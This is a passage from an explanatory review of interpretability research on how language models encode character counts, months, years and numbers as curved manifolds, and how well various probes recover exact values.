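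The researchers took such a boundary from the averaged vectors and tested it on real text. It reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen position where a line break belonged scored higher than a randomly chosen position where one didn't 91% of the time. Part of the error comes from using only three dimensions, and part from cases where Haiku predicted a different next word.

This final step closely resembles how Qwen2.5-7B compares two numbers. In both cases, the two quantities lie along nearly perpendicular directions, and a straight boundary separates the possible answers. Within one task, then, Haiku uses strongly curved encodings to count characters and find the edge of the line, and much straighter ones to decide whether to start a new line.

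The account of how Haiku decides to break a line is also less complete than the account of how it counts characters. It covers only the most likely next token, but many words consist of several tokens. A more thorough model could shift probability to the newline from every word that wouldn't fit. Haiku doesn't seem to do this, because its predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from its predictions for the same text without newlines.

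### Interventions and illusions

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading principal components of the count vectors at one early layer. The model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no comparable effect. The removed subspace could also hold other features in superposition, but the researchers consider this less likely here because the count is active at almost every token.

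The researchers also changed the model's internal character count directly. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, where the true count is 42, they subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another count. They did this in three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, setting the count at "also" six lower than at "called". Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same two kinds of experiment worked for the two-dimensional representation of characters remaining.

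These results show that the model uses the subspace containing the curve. They can't show whether it needs the curve's bends, because both interventions act on all six dimensions at once, including any straight direction among them. Gurnee and colleagues don't report a substitution along the linear probe's direction alone, which would be the natural comparison. The main evidence for the curve itself therefore comes from the boundary heads, whose weights align the two curves at an offset.

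The mechanism also predicts particular mistakes. Some heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in git diffs, which record changes to files, they attend instead to the string @@, where it makes sense to start counting. When the researchers inserted @@ into the "aluminum" passage without changing the line's length, the same heads attended to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted the newline.

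They call such strings visual illusions, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. To check whether any odd insertion would have the same effect, they tried 180 two-character strings. The newline, which originally had a probability of 0.79, usually remained the top prediction. A few strings disrupted this prediction badly, mostly ones that also occur in code, such as >>, }} and ||. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

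When the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two texts was shorter, inserting @@ into one of them could also change the answer, regardless of the order of the options. If the part after @@ was still longer than the other text, Haiku chose the other text. We would expect both results if the model measured length from the @@ instead of from the beginning of the text.

### Other models and other counts

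Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the curve in open models from five families, using text wrapped at 150 characters. They found helix-like curves and features that each cover a stretch of the line. But three components captured 94–98% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, while in Haiku it took six to capture 95%. Linear probes were also less accurate than in Haiku and worked best at later layers, between 3 and 18. The best R² for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.79, which corresponds to a typical error of about 20 characters.

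Probe scores didn't track how well these models predicted newlines. The probe on Pythia-160m had an R² of 0.74, but the model predicted only 36% of the newlines. The probe on Gemma-3-4B had an R² of 0.49, although the Gemma-3 models predicted 64–75%. Size didn't explain performance either. GPT-2-XL predicted 20% and the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%, a gap Sinii and Balagansky attribute to differences in training data. They did not intervene on the activations.

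*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports close counterparts of the boundary heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When the model writes a sentence of a requested length, three heads in layer 18 respond at overlapping distances from the end. When it reads random strings of equal length, the same heads have aligned curves for current position and target length, and the curves show ringing. Patching the tokens that close the earlier strings changed the length the model predicted for the next one. However, the evidence that the curves align comes from measured similarities, and two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study.

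Two workshop papers at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, extend the result. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break lines at one fixed width. The count manifold formed fairly abruptly, just as the model began to place breaks accurately. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did more damage as the manifold took shape.

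In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the order of magnitude of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth and table columns, one component accounted for over 90% of the variance of the average vectors. An encoding that fits almost entirely in one dimension is nearly straight, although they describe this result as a replication of Haiku's curve. In Gemma-2-2B, the vectors for bracket depths 2 to 10 were almost identical, so the component mostly separates depth 0 from the rest.

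In Qwen3-4B, the result for indentation was closer to the Haiku result, because attention heads rearranged the vectors strongly but kept them in order. Heads in the Gemma models rearranged them much less. Orders of magnitude needed four or five components and showed no clear progression in any model. Bassi and Tomar's patching experiments measured only how well a probe could still read the quantity, so they don't show whether the models use these encodings.

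In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used the curve as a training target. They found a helix-like representation of the character count at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe R² of 0.86 and 96.8% of the variance in three components. Removing those components made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions did not. They then trained a small set of added weights to move the layer-5 activations towards an ideal helix, with no reward for correct line breaks. The average distance between the model's break and the correct one fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the newlines reduced it to 4.6, but when the model had five or more earlier lines as context, the two methods differed by only about 0.4 characters.

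The improved helix doesn't account for most of this gain, so the gain isn't strong evidence for the helix. When Todd and colleagues copied just the helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. Training towards the helix had evidently changed other things that the lower error depended on, and copying activations from later layers recovered much of the improvement.

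## The view that the curve comes from the statistics of text

A curve can also appear in a model's activations even if the model never uses it in a computation. In English text, "January" appears near "February" more often than near "July", and "ski" appears near winter months more often than near summer ones. A model that learns to predict words from their neighbours therefore predicts better if it gives January and February similar vectors. If it does the same for every pair of consecutive months, the months end up on a ring. The best evidence for this view is that the ring also appears in word embeddings, which are fixed vectors, one per word, and involve no adding, counting or comparing.

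### From word counts to waves

Karkada and colleagues start with how often pairs of words appear close together. P_ij is the share of all word pairs within 16 words of each other that consist of words i and j, with closer pairs counting more, and P_i is the share of word i. If words appeared independently, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. The normalised co-occurrence measures the departure from that:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

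Each entry in the table is 0 for two words that appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and negative if they do so less often than chance predicts. Embedding methods such as word2vec approximately choose vectors whose dot products match this table as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

Karkada and colleagues then assume a symmetry in which M_ij depends only on how far apart i and j are on the calendar, the timeline or the map. For example, M_ij should be the same for January and February as for November and December.

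A small case shows why this produces sines and cosines. Put six values on a ring, and let the similarity be 1 between a value and itself, 0.5 one step away, 0.2 two steps away and 0.1 between opposite values. In the 6 × 6 similarity matrix, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Now multiply the matrix by a wave that goes round the ring once, vₙ = cos(60°n). The result at position n is

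vₙ + 0.5(vₙ₋₁ + vₙ₊₁) + 0.2(vₙ₋₂ + vₙ₊₂) + 0.1vₙ₊₃

Because cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos b cos a, two points at equal distances on either side of n always add up to a multiple of vₙ. The sum is therefore

(1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1)vₙ = 1.2vₙ

Multiplying the wave by the matrix gives the same wave, 1.2 times as high. A pattern that the matrix only rescales is an *eigenvector* of the matrix, and the scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, and higher-frequency waves are eigenvectors too. Other similarities would give other eigenvalues but the same waves, as long as the similarities depended only on distance.

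| Wave | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.5 | – (PCA subtracts it) |
| Once round the ring (cosine and sine) | 1.2 each | 69% |
| Twice round the ring (cosine and sine) | 0.4 each | 23% |
| Alternating up and down | 0.3 | 9% |

These waves are the principal components of the vectors, and the size of each is proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue. The first two coordinates of value n are 0.63 cos(60°n) and 0.63 sin(60°n), so the values lie on a circle in those two dimensions. An embedding with too few dimensions drops the weakest waves first. The weakest waves are the fast ones when similarity fades gradually with distance, as it does here.

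The theory predicts that the months form a circle in two dimensions that rises and falls twice in the third, as the ring in Mistral 7B does. A timeline has two ends, so its waves needn't complete whole cycles. If similarity fades slowly over the range, the first component is about half a wave, rising from one end to the other, and the second is a full wave. Together they trace an arch, and later components add ripples. For places, the strongest waves vary slowly across the map.

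This also explains why linear probes do well on such curves. For evenly spread values, half a wave is so nearly straight that it predicts the position along the timeline with an R² of about 0.99. A ring is harder, because the values jump where the last meets the first. With many values, a linear probe that can use the first m circles reaches

R² = (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/m²)

which is 0.61 for one circle, close to the 0.63 for ten digits, and 0.94 for ten circles. Karkada and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components for a quantity like time, and only with the square root of that number for places.

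### Tests on embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. How often two months or two years appeared together depended mostly on how far apart they were in time, and fell roughly exponentially with that distance. The leading components of the embeddings closely followed the predicted curves, with some exceptions. "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, and the years of the two World Wars put kinks in the timeline because so many articles are about them.

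However, the researchers calculated these embeddings directly from the co-occurrence table, so the waves follow mathematically once the symmetry holds. Language models are a harder test, but in Gemma 2 2B, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" gave a similar circle, and prompts with years gave a similar arch. Years that share their last digits also had similar activations, because Gemma processes each digit as a separate token. For US states, the researchers set aside the first component, which mainly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest. They judged the match mostly by comparing plots.

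Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, quantified the month result on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia. Distance on the calendar predicted the co-occurrence of individual month pairs with an R² of 0.87. The first four components of the embeddings matched the predicted positions with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. They also extended the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, how often two chords appear together changes little if both are transposed or inverted. From this they derived the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of keys in music theory, which earlier researchers had found in chord embeddings.

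In the most informative test, Karkada and colleagues removed the apparent source of the circle by setting every month–month entry in the table to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. In a 1,000-dimensional embedding of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the deleted values. A table of just the months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but a table of the months and the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

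Their explanation is that the use of thousands of words depends on the time of year. Each of these words adds to the same waves, so the eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only 144 entries. The circle of months is therefore a small part of a seasonal pattern across the vocabulary.

None of this proves that a transformer must have the same geometry, because it learns much more than word pairs. One possible link is that the average attention between tokens across a corpus correlates strongly with their co-occurrence, as *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports. But models also adjust the geometry to the context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the word "May" alone, the word's representation stayed off the circle at every layer, but in a sentence about months it moved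 closer to its proper place with each layer.

### When similarity encodes distance along the curve

The derivation from co-occurrence needs a rule for the similarity of every pair of values. Modell and colleagues need one only for nearby pairs. In addition to the continuous one-to-one map described earlier, they assume that for values z and z′ that are close together,

cosine similarity = g(d(z, z′)²)

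where d is the distance between the values and g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. If the cosine for a small step d is about 1 − cd², the distance between the two vectors is therefore about √(2c) × d. A path along the manifold consists of many such steps, so its length is √(2c) times the corresponding distance in the quantity itself. This remains true even if the similarity between distant values ripples.

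An exactly exponential similarity breaks the assumption because it has a sharp corner at zero. Near there it falls like 1 − d/σ, where σ sets how fast it fades. The distance between neighbouring vectors therefore shrinks only with the square root of the step, so the measured length of the curve grows without limit as the steps get finer. Keeping only a few slow waves removes the corner. This may partly explain why Modell and colleagues found the expected distances in text embeddings only after reducing them to a few principal components. They think the discarded components also hold real structure, because similarity in meaning involves more than a date or a hue.

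To estimate path lengths, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and added up the links. They examined dates and colour names in an OpenAI text-embedding model and the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. For dates, path length had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them, counted around the year. Colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the evidence that path length matched the difference in hue was weak.

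The years appeared in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the path length between two years was not proportional to the number of years separating them. It instead had a correlation of 0.99 with differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The fit is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because the log scale was chosen after the plain one had failed.

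The uneven spacing also conflicts with strict symmetry in calendar years, which would make every one-year step equally long. The statistical view could still be right if writers distinguish recent years more finely, because the symmetry might then hold on a timeline that places recent years further apart. Modell and colleagues didn't compare the spacing with word counts.

### Shapes inherited from other quantities

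A quantity's curve can also come from the curve of another quantity in the model instead of directly from text. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit follows from 3 × 7 = 21. If the model arranges the products of the last digits on a curve, a probe for the answer's last digit may also find one. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested for this in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B, the three models with the addition helix.

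They recorded activations at the equals sign, at five layers, for addition and multiplication problems with numbers up to 99. For each of 108 quantities, such as digits, carries and column sums, they found the subspace in which the average activation changes with the value. They then compared named shapes, including a line, a circle and a helix, with a smooth cubic curve. Whenever one shape clearly fit best, it was either a helix whose radius changes with the value or a torus, which combines two circles.

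For 46 of the quantities, they removed the subspaces of related quantities, which they had listed in advance, from the activations and fitted the shape again. If the shape's lead over the cubic curve grew, they called it *owned*, and otherwise *inherited*. Of 1,330 verdicts, 81% were inherited and 19% owned. The shapes for the answer's digits and the carries were never owned. The shape for the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J was owned at layer 20, where its lead nearly doubled after the removal.

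Finally, they erased the directions that each shape occupied. Compared with erasing random directions, this changed the correct answer's score by at least a set threshold in 42% of the inherited cases and 41% of the owned ones. So in these models, inherited shapes affected the output about as often as owned ones.

The figure of 81% depends heavily on the rule, which counts a shape as inherited if its lead shrinks at all, even if it remains the best fit. For the last digit of a product, a verdict of inherited was almost inevitable, because its average activations are mixtures of those for the product of the last digits. The removal can also delete directions that belong to the quantity itself, while an incomplete list can make an inherited shape look owned. The verdicts overlap, because the same quantities recur at several layers and under three ways of preparing the activations. Kumar and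 colleagues looked only for sources inside the model, so their result doesn't show whether any of the shapes came from text.

### Telling statistics from packing

The packing and statistical accounts of the character-count curve predict much the same shape. In both, the similarity between two values depends on how far apart they are, and fitting these similarities into a few dimensions causes ringing. But in the packing account, the similarities arise because the model keeps values as distinct as it can, while in the statistical account, the model reproduces similarities already in the text.

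The sizes of the waves could help to tell the two explanations apart. Packing a very narrow peak gives the remaining waves nearly equal weight. For an open curve whose similarity fades slowly and exponentially, the variance of the nth component falls as 1/n². Counting components isn't enough, because at that rate six components hold about 91% of the variance, close to the 95% in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

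In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) varied the number of dimensions in small networks trained to compress and rebuild twelve features whose correlations form a ring. Networks whose output step sets negative values to zero placed the features on a ring when they had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when they had six to ten, and all perpendicular to one another when they had twelve. In a larger network that compressed Wikipedia text, the months formed a ring, but as the researchers added dimensions, the months became perpendicular at a lower number of dimensions than Roman numerals did. The ring in these networks therefore depends on both correlated data and some pressure to save space, which can come from a limited number of dimensions or from a penalty on large weights.

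They also removed the correlations by training a network to tell in which direction one US city lies from another, using data in which each pair of cities appeared only once. The network's city vectors still contained a map, from which a linear probe placed unseen cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the map's directions in the vectors reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. The map came from the task, so co-occurrence can't be the only source of such shapes.

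*Inducing Fourier Geometry* (2026) reports another cause. A training penalty that pulled the representations of similar stars together produced the same kind of waves in data from six astronomical surveys, including three whose raw measurements did not show them.

The deletion test makes the statistical account stronger than the packing account for months of the year. The packing account applies more directly to character counts, because no word means "42 characters into the line", so a table of word pairs has no row for that position. Researchers could test the statistical account directly by training two models of the same size on texts that differ only in how often the values appear together. If text statistics shape the curve, it should differ between the two models.

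### Inherited curves in use

Karkada and colleagues expect models to use these curves, and they cite addition and line breaking as examples. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending helps because it lets later layers read more functions of the quantity with a weighted sum. A model might therefore keep, or sharpen, a curve it first learned from word statistics.

*Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) shows that a curve can be useful even if it comes from neither text nor the task. Its researchers added a training penalty that pushed the number vectors towards a helix. This raised accuracy on new addition problems, averaged over training, from 18% to 70% in models with 53 million parameters and little arithmetic in their training data. A helix with the numbers in shuffled order made the models worse, and the correct helix made them worse at multiplication. A model can also have a suitable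 curve and not use it. Llama-3.1-8B seems not to use its circle of months, since it counts through the months with the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found.

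## Which probes recover a number exactly

Probes in early studies could estimate a number from a model's activations but could rarely recover it exactly. This could be because the model represents numbers imprecisely, which would explain some of its arithmetic errors, or because researchers trained the probes on the wrong target function.

A probe can be trained to recover a number's approximate value, its exact value, or its remainder after division by a number such as 10. For 437, an approximate value would be something like 430 or 450, and the remainder after division by 10 is 7. Recovering the approximate value requires only a weighted sum that rises with the number. Recovering the exact value requires an error below one half, however large the number is, and recovering the remainder requires no information about size. A probe can therefore succeed at the approximate value and fail at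 the remainder, or the reverse, while an exact reading gives both.

### A high R² and few close predictions

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, fitted ridge probes to LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral-7B as the models read addition problems. The numbers had 2 to 10 digits, with 1,000 problems for each length, and the probes predicted each number's logarithm. R² was high at every layer, but fewer than half of each layer's predictions came within 1% of the true number.

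Both results are possible because the numbers cover a wide range. On these data, a probe that recovered only the number of digits would reach an R² of about 0.99. A probe with normally distributed errors would need an R² of about 0.99999 to get half of its predictions within 1%.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on the same target. It had no clear advantage over the linear probe, so they concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. But the logarithm is a poor target for testing whether a probe can recover exact values. Changing a ten-digit number by one changes its logarithm by roughly a billionth, so errors in the last digits barely affect either probe's training loss. The researchers left open whether the models' encoding was imprecise or had a nonlinear form that they had missed.

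Mistral-7B reads numbers one digit at a time, and one patching experiment suggested that it also represents each digit separately. Replacing the activation at the 6 in 5678 + 1234 with one from a run on 9999 changed the answer from 6912 to 7212, as if the first number had become 5978. A probe at that position could estimate the value of all the digits read so far, but the patch carried over only one digit.

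### Turning two weighted sums into a digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) first looked at the errors that models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored a number as a value on a line, noise would mostly produce small errors. When it compared two numbers that differed in a single digit, it was wrong 8% of the time if that was the hundreds digit and 6% if it was the units digit. These errors suggested that the model represents each digit separately, so Levy and Geva trained a *circular probe* for each one.

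A circular probe has two weight vectors. For a digit t, least squares fits one weighted sum to cos(36°t) and the other to sin(36°t). The two outputs are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and the point's angle gives the digit:

digit = angle × 10/360°, rounded to the nearest whole number

For the tens digit of 375, the targets are cos 252° = −0.31 and sin 252° = −0.95. If the weighted sums are −0.20 and −0.70, converting them to an angle, the only nonlinear step before rounding, gives 254°. Dividing by 36° per digit gives 7.06, which rounds to 7. Both sums are closer to zero than their targets, but by a similar factor, so the angle hardly changes.

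Levy and Geva used the numbers up to 2,000 and held out 200 of them. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the held-out numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In Mistral's best layer, they made no errors. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so tokenization doesn't require it to separate the digits.

A probe that used a single circle for the whole value recovered the right number less than 1% of the time. With 2,000 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 0.18° apart, compared with 36° for ten digits. The base also matters when a number is split into digits. Bases other than 10 rarely gave more than 20% accuracy, except base 5, which did better but stayed well below base 10.

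A probe can read the tens digit from a smooth circle of period 100 and the hundreds digit from one of period 1,000, so these results don't establish that the models store separate digits. On the period-100 circle of the number helix, the numbers 70 to 79 lie between 252° and 284.4°. If a probe turns the whole circle back by 16.2°, they all fall within 18° of 252°, so they all round to the digit 7. The two accounts imply different patterns of error. On a smooth circle, the probe should misread the tens digit most often for numbers ending in 0 or 9, because they lie closest to the boundary between digits.

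To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the signs of one digit's two coordinates at layer 3. This moves the digit halfway around its circle, turning the 7 into a 2, for example, so the model should answer 325. It gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. The equivalent change along a linear probe's direction succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles evidently affect the answer, but Levy and Geva had to multiply the reversed coordinates by 19, and they suspect that the model also represents the number in other ways.

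### Four probes on the same embeddings

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) compares four probes on the token embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

| Probe | How it produces a number |
|---|---|
| Linear | One weighted sum, rounded |
| Log-linear | One weighted sum for the logarithm, converted back and rounded |
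| Binary | A score for each candidate, based on the candidate's binary digits |
| Sinusoidal | A score for each candidate, based on sines and cosines of the candidate |

Each number has only one embedding, so a probe tested on 437 must predict its value using only what it learned from other numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues used 20-fold cross-validation, dividing the numbers into 20 groups and testing each group with a probe trained without it.

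The sinusoidal probe computes

score(i) = (W_out s(i)) · (W_in x)

The matrix W_in reduces the embedding x to 100 values, s(i) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of the candidate i, and W_out maps that list into the same 100 dimensions. The candidate with the highest score is the answer. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, so the probe is a linear classifier with one weight vector per number. Unlike in an ordinary classifier, these weights must be combinations of the sines and cosines in s(i). The probe can therefore calculate a weight vector for 437 without having seen its embedding, whereas an ordinary classifier would need training examples of 437 to learn one.

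The sinusoidal probe recovered the exact number almost perfectly in nearly every model and consistently beat the other three. When Kadlčík and colleagues gave the probes random vectors, or shuffled the real embeddings among the numbers, accuracy fell to zero, so the waves built into the probe can't produce correct answers without matching structure in the embeddings.

The comparison puts the linear probe at a disadvantage, though. For numbers from 0 to 999, a probe with an R² of 0.9999 still has a typical error of 2.9 and would give the right number only about one time in seven. Even the smallest models' embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, more than the number of training examples, and the researchers mention no penalty on large weights for the two regression probes. Low accuracy here shows only that a linear probe failed to recover exact values, and the embeddings may still encode approximate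 ones.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings show little sign of waves, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them, yet the model gets 99.95% of additions and 99.63% of subtractions right. The probe's failure therefore didn't mean that the model couldn't handle numbers precisely. The model could manage without orderly embeddings if its early layers convert each number token into a more useful form, but it is unknown whether they do.

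In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the embeddings of these four numbers to fit the wave pattern it had learned from the others. The model's error rate on additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. The improvement suggests that the model uses the wave pattern, but Kadlčík and colleagues changed only four embeddings and did not compare the result with other changes of the same size.

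Misread embeddings explain only a small part of this model's errors. In the main addition test, the inputs ran from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only misread number that could appear. It occurred in about 0.4% of the pairs, but 4.6% of the wrong additions involved it. In subtraction, misread numbers appeared in about 0.6% of the pairs and only 0.4% of the errors.

### Numbers in hidden layers and ordinary text

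Embeddings are only a model's starting point. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, probed every layer of six models as they read numbers in recipes, legal documents, medical codes and word problems. Their new probe learns the waves instead of using a fixed list:

score(i) = Σ aₖ sin(fₖi + φₖ)(wₖ·x)

Each weighted sum wₖ·x sets the strength of one wave. The probe also learns each wave's height aₖ, frequency fₖ and starting point φₖ. Ideally, the waves reinforce one another at the correct number and largely cancel elsewhere.

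In most cases, both sinusoidal probes recovered more than 90% of the held-out numbers, and most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but one trained on arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary text. The study left out models above 30 billion parameters, so it did not retest OLMo 2 32B.

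The conclusion about longer numbers, which these models split into several tokens, also depended on the probe. At the last token of a number, the sinusoidal probe recovered the previous token's digits with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. TunedLens, a general tool that translates activations into next-token predictions, recovered number tokens from at most two positions back, and only about half the time.

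A probe can also cause errors itself. When Štefánik and colleagues tested their probe on weekdays and months, all the errors were on the first item in the list, even after they reversed the order. They suspect the probe has a blind spot at zero. A similar blind spot could explain why the earlier probe misread 0 in Llama 3 1B, in which case the embedding may not have been at fault.

To test whether later layers can use this format, the researchers took multiplication and division problems that models had got wrong and moved the activations towards a vector that the probe decoded as the correct answer. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. This doesn't show that the models had already computed the correct answers, because the researchers supplied them and chose the best intervention strength for each layer.

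### Reading the result of a sum

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, probed Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign of three-digit additions, just before the model writes its answer. Gemma writes one digit at a time, and nearly all its errors on these sums include a wrong hundreds digit, so they chose that digit as the probing target. They used 800 problems, balanced between right and wrong answers.

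A linear regression, with its output rounded to the nearest digit, did badly at every layer. A circular probe, a two-layer network and a linear classifier with ten weight vectors all reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers. Since the classifier is also linear, the regression failed because of its target, the digit's numerical value. In Gemma's later layers, the digits lie roughly on a circle. If they were evenly spaced on it, the best linear fit, once rounded, would identify almost none of them.

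Sun and colleagues then trained the probes on sums of numbers with three to five digits and applied them to word problems that Gemma solved in free-form text. The table gives each probe's best accuracy on the first digit of the result.

| Probe | Correct digit | Digit the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 5% | 3% |
| Circular | 49% | 66% |
| Ten weight vectors | 64% | 87% |
| Two-layer network | 69% | 85% |

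The linear regression did worse than random guessing among ten digits, as we would expect from rounding the output of a straight-line fit to a circle. The circular probe did worse than the classifier here, perhaps because the classifier's ten separate weight vectors can also handle unevenly spaced digits.

On the original sums, probes could read the correct hundreds digit with over 90% accuracy, even though the model got many of the problems wrong. At layer 5, a two-layer network could already read the input digits with 88–100% accuracy, but the result was not readable until much later, which suggests that the probes were not doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues think the late layers hold partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the probes learn to refine. They found similar results in the model Phi-3. The probes targeted only a single digit, so these results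 do not show that the whole sum is readable.

### How far an approximate value goes

A linear probe for a number's logarithm is still a good choice when a rough value is enough. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports that one such probe on Mistral-7B had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3% on synthetic prompts with mixed notation, which is an error of about 10 for the number 437. On numbers in scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%. The paper attributes the better result on synthetic prompts partly to their fixed format. A probe trained on ordinary notation had an R² of only 0.56 when tested on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 when tested on ordinary notation.

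Comparisons based on two numbers' predicted sizes became less accurate once the numbers were within a factor of two, and fell to chance when they were within about 15% of each other. A linear classifier trained directly to identify the larger number generally did better, and much better in four of the seven models. The classifier used activations from the end of the prompt rather than from the numbers' own tokens, so it may have picked up a comparison the model had already computed.

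An approximate value and a remainder can together give an exact number. Suppose one probe places a number within 10 of 440. If a second probe gives the last digit as 7, the number could be 437 or 447. If the second probe instead gives the remainder after division by 100 as 37, the number must be 437.

### Periodic peaks without readable remainders

Because the best probes rely on waves, a strong wave of period 10 might seem to guarantee that a probe can read the last digit. Fu and colleagues showed that it doesn't. They trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of text and looked for periodic patterns in the embeddings of 0 to 999. All of them had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The researchers then trained linear classifiers to find the remainder after division by T and reported

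κ = (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T)

as a percentage, so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Network | κ for T = 2 | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | about 0 | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |

The plain LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer. If we sort the numbers into ten groups by their last digit, the total power at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on how far apart the groups' average embeddings are. A classifier's accuracy also depends on the spread within each group, which doesn't affect that power, so a larger peak doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

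Fu and colleagues illustrate this with an embedding that has a single coordinate:

e(n) = 5 × (last digit of n) + B × (number of complete tens in n)

If B is 0.03, numbers ending in 7 map to values between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 map to values between 40 and 43, so cutoffs can separate all ten groups. If B is 31, the values for numbers ending in 7 range from 35 to 3,104, and those for numbers ending in 8 range from 40 to 3,109. The averages of neighbouring groups are 5 apart in both cases, so the power at period 10 is the same. But the best linear classifier's accuracy drops from almost 100% to about 11%.

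Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can look for a direction in which the groups are far apart relative to their spread. The LSTM's best ratio of separation to spread was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward as the residual stream does, only partly fixed this.

Word frequency alone can produce the peaks. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to its frequency, the transformer's embeddings had nearly the same peaks, but the remainders were no longer readable. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated documents, κ for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. So the remainders become readable only if the model learns from the contexts in which numbers appear.

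Learning arithmetic can also lead a model to encode a number's last digit on a circle, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, each output token was a sum that wrapped around at 1,000, and a circular probe read the last digit of held-out number tokens with 84% accuracy. When every number fitted into one token, no sum wrapped around, and the probe's accuracy was 11%, close to chance.

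In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, κ was at least 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, it was near or below zero in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where it was 84. Llama 3 8B was among the low-scoring models, yet the sinusoidal probe recovers the exact number from the same kind of embedding, and that number determines the remainder. The embeddings therefore contain enough information to determine the remainder after division by 7, but a probe that computes seven weighted sums cannot extract it.

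## Dates, places and the night sky

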